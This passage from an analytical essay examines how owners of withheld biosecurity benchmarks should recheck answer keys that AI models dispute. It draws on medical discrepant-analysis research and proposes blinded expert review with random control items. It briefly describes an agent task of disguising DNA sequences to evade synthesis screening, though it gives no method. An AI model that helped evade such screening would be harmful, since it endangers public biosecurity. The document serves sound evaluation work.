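The method's defenders replied that the comparison with culture was also biased, often more so. They argued that discrepant analysis usually estimated specificity better than culture alone did, with little remaining bias. Hadgu disputed this in a later paper, *Discrepant analysis*, using a published example in which the method substantially overstated both sensitivity and specificity. Hadgu also objected on principle to using a new test to help decide who has the disease.

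The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, agreed with the critics. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 people and disagree on nine. A perfect third test shows that the new test is right about eight of those nine. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 people they agree on. The table is calculated from the FDA's counts.

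| New test | Against the older test | After settling disputes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results correct | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Settling the disputes brings specificity closer to the truth, as the defenders said it would. But it also supports the other side, because sensitivity was already too high and ends up more than 11 points too high. A model's score on a biology test corresponds most closely to the top row, where settling the disputes increases the error from half a point to three points. The condition given earlier explains why this example comes out worse than the one with 300 items. The new test was right in eight disputes (g = 8) but shared seven errors with the older test (m = 7), so g is well below 2m, which is 14.

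The FDA adds that apparent agreement would rise even if a coin flip settled each dispute, because results can change from disagreement to agreement but never back. On the 300-item test, settling the 127 disputed items by coin flip would raise the model's score from 57.7% to about 79%. A higher score after re-review is therefore not evidence that the reviewers were right.

The third test also needs to be independent of the new one. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* discusses four studies of a DNA-based test for gut infections that settled disputes using other DNA-based methods. When only the new test had found a pathogen, those methods generally confirmed its result, as expected from methods that work in much the same way. When only the standard methods had found one, the dispute was more often settled in their favor.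 An expert who reads the models' arguments before deciding, or who asks another AI model for help, is also less independent of the models, which is likely to make a higher.

According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased, but practice still varies. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports that a third test of 86 disputed results agreed with the new system in 55 and with the comparison test in 31. The researchers published those counts and left the original results unchanged. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%" after further testing of 62 disputed results, although 34 of them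 remained unresolved.

The medical objection applies fully to claims about how good a model is, but less to repairing an answer key. The owner of a biology test will use the same questions on future models, and so benefits from every error that experts correctly remove. Still, the new score isn't automatically a fair measure of the model that prompted the corrections.

### Rekeying, deleting or keeping an item

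After re-review, the owner can rekey an item, delete it or keep it. The scores below are for the same 300-item test, where the true score is 60.0%.

| What the owner does with items on which reviewers reject the key | Flawless reviewers | Reviewers who also reject 10% of sound disputed keys |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Rekeys them | 60.7% | 64.5% |
| Deletes them | 60.3% | 62.8% |

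When the reviewers are wrong, deleting an item distorts the score less than rekeying it, because deletion removes the model's miss without counting it as a correct answer. Rekeying can also penalize later models for improving at the skill being tested. If the reviewers rekey a sound troubleshooting item to the textbook answer, a later model that notices the practical clue will be marked wrong where its predecessor was marked right. If the owner deletes the item instead, that improvement doesn't affect the score.

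Rekeying is better when the right answer is clear, because it keeps an item that experts have examined with unusual care. Rekeying is usually possible in mathematics, and Epoch AI repaired most of the faulty FrontierMath problems. Laboratory questions will more often have no single defensible answer, which makes rekeying impossible. On a multiple-response item, the owner may be able to drop only the disputed statement. In the earlier yeast example, removing statement D would leave six statements to score, although guessing would become slightly easier.

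When Nahum and colleagues trained models on data whose labels other models had disputed with high confidence, reversing those labels worked better than deleting the examples. When they picked the examples at random, deletion worked better because most of the reversed labels had been right. Training differs from testing, but a test owner must also weigh keeping an item against the risk of adding a new error.

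Deleting disputed items is much worse than rechecking them. Suppose the owner drops the 13 wrongly keyed items along with 40 sound ones on which several models gave the same wrong answer. The model's score rises to 70.0% (173 of 247), although its ability hasn't changed. It now fails 74 sound items instead of 114, so the test has lost more than a third of its room to show improvement. The lost sound items are also ones on which strong models share a mistake, and on a test of practical judgment those may be the most informative.

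Leaving disputed keys unchanged keeps new scores comparable with old ones, but any wrong keys among them limit how high a model can score. If 15 of 300 keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, and its owner might mistake the missing 5% for a gap in its knowledge. This limit matters little while the best models score around 60%.

### Rescoring the expert baseline

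The human specialists' score was based on the old answer key, so it has to be recalculated with the new one. If the owner rescores only the model, the comparison will use one key for the model and another for the specialists.

Rescoring could raise or lower the specialists' baseline score. Suppose they had answered all 300 items and the owner correctly rekeys 13. If the specialists gave the true answer on 6 of those and the old key's answer on 2, their score rises by 1.3 percentage points. If they gave the true answer on 2 and the old key's answer on 6, because they had learned the same habits as the question writers, it falls by 1.3 points. False corrections always lower their score. If specialists score about 22% and the owner wrongly rekeys 11 sound items, they lose credit for two or three items, or about 0.8 percentage points, while the model gains 3.8.

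If only models can trigger a re-review, the specialists' answers are also one-sided evidence. When a model matches a wrong key that most specialists reject, nobody examines the question, and those specialists stay marked wrong. If most models had rejected the key, the question would have been flagged.

To rescore the baseline, the owner needs each specialist's answer to each item. With only total scores, the owner would have to ask specialists to answer the changed items again. For free-text items, someone must also regrade the specialists' answers against the new rubric, ideally without knowing which answers came from people.

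A small shift in the baseline matters more when a safety threshold is a multiple of it. If the threshold is twice the baseline, every point added to the baseline raises the threshold by two. Ho and Berg describe a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which Anthropic measured the model's help to participants as a multiple of a 25% score achieved with the internet alone. The same arithmetic applies there, although the trial didn't use the kind of answer key discussed here.

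Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001), in *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia*, note that relative measures of accuracy, such as ratios, are less prone to bias than absolute ones when researchers have confirmed only some of the results. "The model scores 2.7 times as high as specialists" may therefore be less biased than "the model scores 60.7%", provided the model's and specialists' scores use the same key and the review didn't favour either side.

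### The cost of each kind of error

An uncorrected answer key can hide a dangerous ability. In the 300-item example, the original key lowers the model's score by 2.3 points, but the lost points may not be spread evenly across topics. If the question writers were out of date on one technique, most of the nine correct answers marked wrong could concern that technique, and the model would appear weak where it is strongest. This matters most before a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them if later tests reveal more ability.

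A false correction overstates what the model can do. The developer may then add filters that block legitimate questions from biologists, or delay a useful model. For a single release decision, this is probably the safer mistake. Over several releases it is less safe, because a false correction also makes the test less sensitive and can hide later gains in the practical skills that worry biosecurity experts.

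One could try to weigh the two costs item by item. If leaving a wrong key in place costs U and rekeying a sound item costs F, the owner should rekey whenever the chance that the key is wrong exceeds

F / (U + F)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the threshold for changing a key is 50%. If hiding an ability is three times as harmful as the other error, the threshold drops to 25%, and the panel's flag alone would justify a change in the earlier example, where 46% of flagged keys were wrong. But an owner who followed this rule would knowingly add many wrong answers to the key. It seems better to keep the key as accurate as possible and be cautious in the release decision, for instance by requiring safeguards at a lower score.

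On an ordinary benchmark, a company that wants to advertise its model gains when reviewers accept the model's answers and raise its score, but on a biosecurity test a higher score may lead to expensive safeguards. Ho and Berg note that developers arguably have an incentive to underreport dangerous biological capabilities or to test for them insufficiently. A developer with that incentive would have little reason to point out that a wrong key had lowered its model's score. Ho and Berg also suggest that third-party evaluations may deserve more trust, and the same presumably applies to third-party decisions about disputed keys.

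### Which conclusions survive

The main finding on VCT, that leading models outscore individual virologists, would hold even if a fair number of keys were wrong. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, about twice the virologists' average of 22.1%. In the worst case, o3 matched every wrong key and the virologists gave the true answer each time, so correcting a key would take a point from o3 and give one to the virologists. Even then, about 11% of the keys, or 35 of the 322 items, would have to be wrong before the two scores met. The figure is 15% for GPT-5.5 and nearly 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

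That bound is very conservative. If a model gives the true answer on as many wrongly keyed items as it matches the wrong key on, correcting those items doesn't change its score. At an error rate as high as FrontierMath's, the arithmetic alone can't guarantee the result, but only an improbable pattern of answers would overturn it.

The claim that o3 is twice as good as experts is weaker than the claim that it beats them. If 5% of VCT's answer keys were wrong, the true ratio could lie between 1.4 and 2.9, depending on how o3 and the experts answered the affected questions. Errors on that scale could change whether o3 triggers a safety policy that requires action at twice the expert average, but not one that requires action when a model passes the average.

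Comparisons between similar models depend on the items where their answers differ. If 16 VCT keys are wrong and two successive models give different answers on four of those items, correcting the keys could change the gap by at most eight items, or 2.5 points. That would happen only if one model matched all four old keys and the other gave all four true answers. Even then, GPT-6.2 Astra would keep about half a point of its three-point lead over its predecessor, but the one-point spread among the top five open-weight models on HPCT could easily disappear. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after others revised the test.

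Close comparisons become even less reliable when experts recheck only the keys that one developer's models dispute, because false acceptances will mostly favour those models. In the 300-item example, a 10% false-acceptance rate adds 3.8 points to the score of the model whose disputes reviewers examine, enough to create or erase a lead as small as gpt-oss's over DeepSeek R1.

When the scores are close, wrong keys can also make a model seem to fall short of experts when it doesn't. Suppose a small open-weight model scores 20% on a test where specialists average 22%, and 5% of the keys are wrong. If the model gives the true answer on 60% of the wrongly keyed items and never matches a wrong key, its true score is 23%. Unless the specialists' average also rises after the correction, the model has passed them, and the original score would have given its developer false reassurance.

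## What secrecy changes about the method

Land and Bikel had 114 models' answers to about 21,000 public questions. The withheld biology tests have between 96 and 322 questions each, and Reflection AI compared 13 models on them. Someone checking these tests has much less data and can't freely show the questions to anyone, and most of the people they work with have a stake in the result.

### Few models and few questions

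The small number of models is the bigger problem for statistical detection. A detector uses one column of the response matrix to assess each question, and with 13 models that column has 13 entries, however long the test is. Repeated runs make each entry more reliable but don't add more entries.

The chance error in a correlation across n models is roughly 1/√(n − 3), or 0.32 for 13 models and 0.09 for 114. In the earlier example, the sound cheese item had a correlation of +0.27 with the models' ability, and the wrongly keyed sauerkraut item had a correlation of −0.36. If a test had 95 items like the cheese one and five like the sauerkraut one, a checker who flagged every negative correlation across 114 models would flag all five wrong keys and probably nothing else. With 13 models, the checker would flag about four wrong keys and 18 sound ones.

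A real panel of 13 would probably do worse. Reflection AI's panel included three DeepSeek models, two GLM models and two Kimi models, and models from one family tend to share mistakes. The models were also close in ability, with HPCT scores from 48.3% to 61%. The forced-ceiling test flags questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, and that pattern is hard to detect when the models are about equally strong.

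One remedy is to estimate each model's ability from several tests together. Reflection AI's comparison covers 503 questions across the four tests. But Beam ranked first on HPCT, tied for third on VCT-v2, and ranked eighth on MBCT and WCB. Some of that variation is noise, but if the rest reflects separate abilities, a pooled estimate could make correct HPCT answer keys look suspicious.

The test's owner is better placed than any developer to find wrong answer keys this way. SecureBio's dashboard already combines each model's results into a "Bio Capabilities Index" that could serve as the ability estimate.

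Refusals shrink the panel further, and unevenly. If seven of 13 models refuse an item, the chance error in a correlation across the remaining six is nearly 0.6, which makes the correlation almost worthless. Those seven may include some of the best models, as Claude Opus 4's and GPT-5.4's results on HPCT suggest. The most hazardous items are also likely to lose the most answers. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio's paper on tests of AI agents, marks a model's result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half the samples. A checker could sensibly treat an item the same way when half the panel refuses it.

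Experts can read every question in a small test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which used SecureBio's tests, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that the experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question. At half an hour each, one reviewer could get through the current versions of all four tests (675 questions) in about 340 hours. Land and Bikel's questions would take more than 10,000 hours. A careful re-review takes longer than answering a question, and few people have both the expertise and the clearance, but model disagreement still saves much less time here than on a huge public benchmark, where that saving makes it attractive. Reading every question also avoids the one-sided corrections that inflate a model's score.

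### What each step exposes

Closed models run on their developers' servers, so a checker who uses closed models from five developers has to send every question to five companies. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its tests. When it runs a private test on a developer's behalf, it keeps the solutions to itself and reports only overall scores, so that the developer can't work on particular questions. It also adds canary strings, unique sequences of characters that help trace leaked copies, and keeps holdout sets that it shares with no one outside. These rules protect the answers better than the questions, because even a holdout question reaches the developer's servers when SecureBio puts it to a closed model, unless the developer makes special arrangements.

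Developers sometimes have the answer keys too. Reflection AI needed them because it scored all four tests itself. Its copy of WCB also included a reference explanation and a rubric for every question, and Reflection AI gave both to the three grading models.

Other projects have already spread the questions further. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners worked on questions from VCT, HPCT, MBCT and WCB, some with the help of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They received the questions as PDFs and took notes in Google Docs, and the study's platform recorded every call to a model. The text of many questions has therefore probably passed through all three companies' systems. The researchers limited the exposure by giving each test a code name and denying the data collectors access to the unpublished answers.

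A checker can avoid sending questions out by running open-weight models on a private computer. These models also refuse less often. On BioTIER's high-risk prompts, Reflection AI found that ten of its 13 models refused no more than 35.9%. The loss in ability depends on the test. The best open-weight score on MBCT was 59.3%, above the 56.2% that SecureBio measured for GPT-5.5, but the best on HPCT was 61%, below GPT-5.5's 64.7%. On WCB, the best open-weight score was 47.9%, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.5 and, with refusals excluded, 63.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. An open-weight panel would therefore probably lack some of the knowledge in the best closed models.

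Storing the models' answers creates a second risk. Ten runs of five models on 100 items produce 5,000 answers, possibly with explanations, which together would make a far more readable guide than the test itself. But a checker can't easily avoid storing them. SecureBio had one week of access in April 2026 to GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off. If someone questions a key in May, the stored answers may be the only record of how that version responded.

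There is evidence that such answers help beginners. Zhang and colleagues found that people with access to models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks as people with only the internet. But anyone can ask the same models, which weakens the case for worrying about the archive. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The archive adds the most risk when it holds answers from unreleased model versions that have no safeguards and that the public can't use.

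Follow-up questions can disclose the key. In the earlier example about a yeast culture that stopped growing, a checker might ask a closed model why the cause isn't a lack of sugar. Anyone who reads that prompt can guess the keyed answer. A list of disputed statements gives away more. Each statement on a multiple-response item is either correct or incorrect, so if a checker tells a developer that its model disagrees with the key on statement D, the developer knows whether D is keyed as correct. It can then train the model on that answer. SecureBio reports only overall scores to prevent this.

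The list is also hazardous because it identifies the few points on which published knowledge, expert opinion and AI advice conflict. Someone working alone would most need help with those points.

### The hazard of a corrected key

One could argue that the owner of a test on dangerous pathogens should leave a wrong answer key uncorrected. If someone steals the test, a wrong answer may lead them to waste weeks on failed work. The corrected answer would prevent that, and its justification would explain why the tempting alternative fails, which may also help them with problems that aren't on the test.

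People who build these tests take a version of this argument seriously. For Reflection AI's trial with 20 novices, the consultancy Nemesys Insights and outside experts wrote a rubric for grading plans to reconstruct a dangerous virus. They deliberately left out several key indicators so that the rubric itself wouldn't be hazardous. They accepted that this made the grading less accurate, since a plan that lacks one of the omitted elements can score as well as one that includes it.

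For most questions, though, the argument overstates what a correction adds. If HPCT had five wrong keys, a thief would already have 95 correct ones, and correcting the other five would add only about 5%. If the panel was right, the corrected answer is the one that several strong models give when asked, so a malicious reader would learn mainly that experts had confirmed it. That confirmation has some value, especially if the public versions of the models refuse to answer the question.

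Re-review may produce more dangerous material when experts confirm a key than when they correct it. The record then contains the same bad advice that several leading models give on a particular step, along with how to avoid the mistake. Nobody could get that information by asking the models. An owner who worries about corrected keys should therefore worry at least as much about the notes on confirmed ones.

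The case for leaving an error in place is strongest when the right answer would be a new dangerous method. In SecureBio's screening-evasion task, an agent must disguise a DNA sequence so that companies' safety checks miss it. According to Liu and colleagues, nobody has published a protocol for this. Reflection AI reports that Beam often proposed approaches that weren't in the rubric and got little or no credit. Most of them probably deserved none, since they depended on nobody trying to reconstruct the original sequence. But if one did work, correcting the rubric would mean writing down a new way around DNA screening, along with experts' confirmation that it works.

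Leaving an answer key wrong does harm each time a model is tested. If the writers of a pathogen test misunderstood one technique, every model that understood it would lose the same points. The thief is hypothetical and could get the information elsewhere.

It seems better to correct the key in nearly all cases and restrict the explanation, because scoring software needs only a list of the correct statements. If even the bare answer would be too hazardous, the owner can delete the item, which removes the scoring error without creating any new text. SecureBio already judges whether material is hazardous by checking it against the set of requests that models should refuse under BioTIER, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both.

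### Who can dispute a key

FutureHouse could challenge the answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam because it could read them. On a withheld test, the people who might challenge the keys are the owner's staff, the specialists who wrote or reviewed the questions, the experts who took the test to set the human baseline, and any developers and government bodies that have a copy. The baseline experts are the most independent of the keys, but they have no reason to object unless someone shows them the keyed answers.

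Everyone else has little information to work with. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked developers' reports against a list of what a reader needs to know to interpret a test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most five of 19 applicable criteria for any test. An outsider who can't learn how a developer ran a test can't work out which answer keys differed from the model's answers.

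A developer that scores its own model sees more but has mixed motives, since a high score can impress customers and also lead to expensive safeguards. Reflection AI judged Beam's biological risk relative to comparable open-weight models, so its rivals' scores mattered too. A developer in that position gains by reporting wrong keys that lower its rivals' scores and keeping quiet about those that lower its own model's score. Every report would be accurate, but the comparison would still be biased. The incentive exists whether or not Reflection AI acted on it.

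Developers acknowledge the value of outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside testing can "add robust methodological independence". OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists SecureBio's VCT among the independent evaluations of GPT-5, for which the company provided early versions of the model. But an evaluator that runs its own test is independent only of the developer, because it still has to judge its own answer key.

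SecureBio's principles deal mainly with pressure from developers. It accepts money from firms for some assessments but never lets payment depend on the results, and it discloses whether it was paid. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also publishes corrections to its reports. The principles don't describe a procedure for disputing an answer key.

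The owner of a withheld test has reasons to delay corrections. Admitting many errors would cast doubt on earlier reports, including ones that developers relied on when releasing models. Wrong keys also lower scores, so models seem to have more room to improve on the test than they do. The specialists who wrote the questions may dislike being told they were wrong.

OpenAI withheld only part of GeneBench-Pro, its test of computational biology. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), it published ten of the 129 problems, gave another 50 to Artificial Analysis for independent scoring and kept the other 69. An outside scorer that runs many companies' models can notice when all the rival models agree on an answer that OpenAI's key marks wrong, but it can't do this for the 69 problems OpenAI kept.

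Finding someone competent to settle a dispute is also getting harder. Zhang and colleagues write that even human experts are nearing the point where they can't reliably evaluate the models' performance. Time is also short. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. A test's owner would struggle to find a suitable specialist, get them cleared and have them re-examine a disputed key in that time.

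### What is public about VCT-v2

SecureBio has said that models consistently disagree with experts on a few VCT questions, but that is not the same as reporting a correction. The main public sign of a change is that the test got smaller. It had 322 questions when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the release of 24 July 2026, which Reflection AI calls VCT-V2, has 279.

| | VCT | VCT-v2 |
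|---|---|---|
| Questions with images | 221 | 172 |
| Text-only questions | 101 | 107 |
| Total | 322 | 279 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's score | about 61% | about 61% |

The table shows that the number of text-only questions went up by six, so SecureBio can't have just found 43 bad questions and deleted them. It must also have written new questions, turned some of the image questions into text, or changed how it classifies questions.

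In its December 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio describes VCT-v2 as an "updated, more shortcut-resistant version" of the test. A shortcut is a way to get the right answer without the skill being tested, for instance by noticing that the correct statements are worded more carefully than the others. Shortcuts inflate models' scores, so they are a different fault from the wrong keys that model disagreement detects, which usually lower scores. In its description, SecureBio doesn't mention wrong keys or say that disagreement helped decide which questions to change.

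The published scores make it unlikely that SecureBio removed 43 wrongly keyed questions that GPT-6.2 Astra had missed and left the rest unchanged. The model answers about 196 of the original 322 questions correctly, so that change would have raised its score to about 70%. Removing ten such questions would have raised it only to about 63%, and the loss of some shortcuts could easily have cancelled that gain. The scores are therefore compatible with a few corrected keys or with none.

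The other tests have dated releases too. Reflection AI used the MBCT release of August 2025, the WCB release of February 2026 and the HPCT release of 9 July 2026. GPT-5.5 was tested on HPCT three months before the July release, so its 64.7% and Beam's 61% may come from slightly different questions or answer keys.

An owner can explain such changes and still keep the test secret, as Epoch AI did when it published the number of FrontierMath problems it had corrected and removed. A similar count for VCT-v2, divided into wrong keys, shortcuts and other faults, would show outsiders how reliable the original keys were without revealing any questions.

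## Rules for rechecking disputed keys on a withheld test

If experts recheck only the keys that models dispute, they will miss items on which the models and the key share a mistake. The procedure below therefore adds a random sample of undisputed items. It also hides from reviewers which answers came from the key and which came from models. Several of its rules come from medical research in which clinicians rechecked answers. Others are inferences from the arithmetic of the problem, and the procedure as a whole is untested.

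| Rule | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the flagging rule before seeing scores | Nobody can pick a threshold that suits a particular model | Inference |
| Leave the assessed model out of the panel | Its own answers shouldn't decide which of its misses get a second look | Inference; one experiment suggests the cost is small |
| Mix flagged items with random unflagged ones | The sample can reveal wrong keys that the panel accepts | Standard sampling theory |
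| Give all reviewers some of the same items | The owner can measure how far they agree | Used in a medical study |
| Have specialists answer before they see the key or a model's answer | Neither can influence their first judgment | Used in a medical study |
| Then show both answers unlabelled | Reviewers can't defer to an author or a machine | Inference, with weak indirect evidence |
| Record the key as right, wrong or indefensible | Some items have no correct answer to switch to | Audits have used similar categories |
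| Publish scores on the old and new keys | Readers can see how much the corrections matter | Inference |

### Choosing the items

For a small panel, the owner might flag a statement if at least five models answered it and at least four-fifths of those contradicted the key. A model would count as contradicting the key if it did so in at least seven of ten runs. The exact numbers matter less than setting them before anyone sees a score. When Marshall and colleagues counted refusals, a stricter threshold cut the number of prompts from ten to four. Someone who already knows the scores could, perhaps without meaning to, choose a threshold that gives a favoured model an extra point. The owner can publish the rule in advance because it contains no information about any item.

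*Beyond Accuracy* followed part of this advice. The researchers checked the keys before they analysed the results, but they then scored the same models that had flagged the keys. This probably did no harm, because one of the two wrong keys just listed two sampling methods in the wrong order. The key to a laboratory item is seldom so easy to check.

A simple count is good enough for a panel of this size. When Land and Bikel cut their panel to 15 models, their forced-ceiling test had 85.2% precision in its top 100, compared with 84.7% for top-ten disagreement. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations for their correlation methods, which is more than the owner of a withheld test can usually run.

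The count should measure disagreement with the key, which is different from disagreement among the models. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used the second kind to decide where experts should spend their time. Six models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, and the researchers gave each remark a score:

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here p_c is the share of the n models that chose label c. The score is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all differ. The earlier bread dough item (eight models on one wrong answer, two on the key) would score 0.22, and the yoghurt item, with its scattered answers, would score 0.59. An owner using this formula would recheck the yoghurt item first, although the dough item has the more suspicious key. If every model gave the same wrong answer, the item would score 0.

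The formula suited He and colleagues because they were looking for unclear instructions. Experts labelled some of the disputed remarks and explained their choices, and a model used these explanations to rewrite the labelling guide. Models that followed the new guide matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a guide that two experts had refined over six months. This is decent evidence that a few hours of expert work on disputed cases can achieve a lot, though the study tested a labelling guide rather than an answer key.

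### Leaving out the assessed model

Suppose experts recheck a key only if at least four of the panel's five models reject it. If three other models reject a key and the model under assessment also misses the question, that miss triggers a recheck that could gain it a point. The test owner can avoid this by letting only the other models flag keys.

Leaving out one model has little effect on a large panel's results. When Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4, the new ranking of suspicious items had a correlation of 0.999 with the old one, and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. The effect would be larger on a withheld test with a panel of 13, where each model has more influence. It also makes sense to leave out the assessed model's close relatives, since their mistakes are somewhat more alike. If the assessed model were one of the three DeepSeek models on Reflection AI's panel, ten models would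 remain.

The drawback is that the newest model may be the only one to answer a question correctly, in which case the other models' answers won't reveal that the key is wrong. The test's owner can list the newest model's lone disagreements separately and have experts examine them for the next release. Later models are then scored with any corrected keys, but the score of the model that prompted the correction doesn't change.

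### Control items

Suppose the rule flags 100 of a test's 300 items. The owner draws 50 of the other 200 at random and shuffles them in with the flagged ones. Reviewers who know that every item is under suspicion will expect to find errors, so the owner shouldn't tell them which items were flagged.

The flagged and unflagged items also have to look alike. On a multiple-response test, reviewers can mark every statement in every item as true or false. When they later compare two answers, the unflagged items need an alternative to the key too. This could be the models' most common wrong answer, or an invented one if every model matched the key.

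Other control items test the reviewers. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) asked six medical experts to judge whether models had answered open-ended exam questions correctly. Each expert received 200 answers, including 15 controls for measuring agreement. One expert differed so much from the rest that the researchers discarded that person's work, losing 184 judgments. The other five had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.921 on the controls, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the researchers calculated this figure without the outlier, it overstates agreement among the original six.

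Discarding a dissenting reviewer's answer is riskier on an unusual laboratory question, because that reviewer may be the only one who has worked with the cell line involved. If the owner has confirmed some keys by experiment or from laboratory records, those items make better controls than shared items, which measure only whether reviewers agree. With confirmed keys, the owner can measure how often a reviewer rejects a correct key.

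Another option is a second blind review of part of the material. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, 86 physicians validated 14,982 candidate items, and a blinded subset of 1,000 received an additional independent annotation.

### Answering first, then comparing

The specialist answers each item before seeing the key or any model's answer. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), a study from Google's parent company, Alphabet, used this order to recheck MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Clinicians saw the key only after answering, so that it wouldn't bias them, and the researchers compared agreement before and after they saw it. To measure how much bias this prevents, a study would also need a group that saw the key from the start.

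The specialist's first answer can't settle the dispute, because virologists' answers don't match most VCT keys, even in their own specialties. Next, someone should edit the key and the panel's answer to a similar length and style, since a model's prose can be easy to recognise. The specialist then sees both in random order, without labels, and decides whether one is right, both are defensible or neither is.

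The owner should keep both judgments, because the panel's answer counts for more when a specialist gave it unprompted.

The models' arguments and sources come last, and the owner records any change of mind separately. Hiding the arguments and sources altogether would waste useful information. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they read a model's critiques than when they worked alone.

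### Whether reviewers defer to machines

Little direct evidence shows whether specialists who recheck answer keys defer to a machine's suggestion. Recchia and colleagues report that when clinicians learned that a model did poorly on a set of questions, one group's agreement with it shifted (p = 0.034), while another group's did not. This evidence is indirect, and it is also weak because, with two groups, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 7% of the time. If the effect is real, some clinicians' judgments depended on the model's reputation as well as its answers, which is a reason to hide the source of a suggested answer from the specialists.

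A comparison by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They also tried having experts edit a model's proposed changes to the labelling guide, but got the best results when experts labelled cases and gave their own reasons. The two tasks differed in other ways, so deference to the model may have played no part in the result.

High agreement between experts and a machine is also hard to interpret if the experts saw its findings first. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an AI agent checked the 1,047 labels of a medical calculation test and flagged 279 (26.6%) as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the agents in all seven early reviews, but that result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 59%. Some of the agreement could also be deference if the physicians read the agents' findings before forming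 their own view.

Truong and colleagues suggest that an AI model should review suspicious questions first, so that experts only have to verify its reasoning. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the model identified invalid questions with 98% precision, but nearly all the faults there were in the grading. A test owner could reasonably use such a model to find formatting and grading faults. In disputes about biology, however, specialists would see the model's opinion when they should be forming their own.

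A model should not replace the specialists. In the Polish study, the experts accepted 220 of 743 model answers as correct, while an AI judge accepted 270.

### Verdicts

The owner records each key as right, wrong or indefensible. A key is indefensible if the item, as written, has no single answer that experts could defend.

At least two specialists should judge each item, because one reviewer's failure to find a fault is weak evidence that a key is right. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts settled disagreements between an AI judge and the people who had labelled false statements in medical answers. The experts confirmed errors that individual labellers had missed. The researchers found the same pattern when experts reviewed 124 disputed passages from another dataset, MedExpert.

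If two specialists disagree, a third can decide. If the third can't decide, the owner should leave the key unchanged and count it as unresolved. Land and Bikel gave their AI grader a similar option, "unsure", for items that were too specialised or had too little evidence.

Models should not vote at this stage. *MedPRMBench* kept proposed corrections only if at least two of three models supported them, and excluded 1,600 candidate items that failed this test. On a biosecurity test, such a rule would tend to remove the items on which specialists know something that the models don't.

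*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* suggests that the owner keep an indefensible item, rather than delete it, and change its key to "not applicable", so that a model earns the point by recognising that the question can't be answered. That is a useful skill, but it isn't laboratory troubleshooting, and deletion seems simpler for a test like VCT.

### Estimating the number of wrong keys

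Suppose reviewers find that 20 of the 100 flagged keys are wrong, along with one of the 50 keys drawn from the other 200 items. The estimated total is

W = w_F + N_U × (w_S / n_S) = 20 + 200 × (1/50) = 24

Here w_F is the number of wrong keys among the flagged items, N_U is the number of unflagged items, n_S is the number of those items sampled, and w_S is the number of wrong keys in that sample. The estimated 24 wrong keys make up 8% of the test.

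The 20 wrong keys come from a complete count, so only the estimated four among the unflagged items has sampling error. One wrong key in a sample of 50 gives a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of almost zero to 10.7%, and the upper end is about 21 of the 200 unflagged items. Reviewers have already found 21 wrong keys, so the interval for the total runs from roughly 21 to 41. The upper end would fall to about 39 if the calculation accounted for the sample covering a quarter of the unflagged items.

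If reviewers checked a larger sample of 100 unflagged items and found two wrong keys, the estimate would still be 24, but the range would narrow to about 22 to 34. Finding no wrong keys in a small sample of 50 wouldn't prove that all 200 unflagged items are sound, because that result is compatible with up to 14 wrong keys among them.

This range doesn't account for the reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly reject 2% of correct keys, or about one in 50, the single error found in the sample could easily be theirs. The owner needs the confirmed control items to judge how likely that is. At least one more specialist should check any unflagged key that the reviewers reject, because the calculation counts each rejection as four errors.

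The owner can also use this sample to adjust a model's score. Suppose the model matched the one wrong key in the sample. Correcting that key removes one point, and scaling up suggests that the model has about four undeserved points across the 200 unflagged items. On a 300-item test, removing all four would lower its score by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the one known error. The owner should report the larger adjustment as an estimate, since nobody knows which other three keys are wrong.

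### Objections

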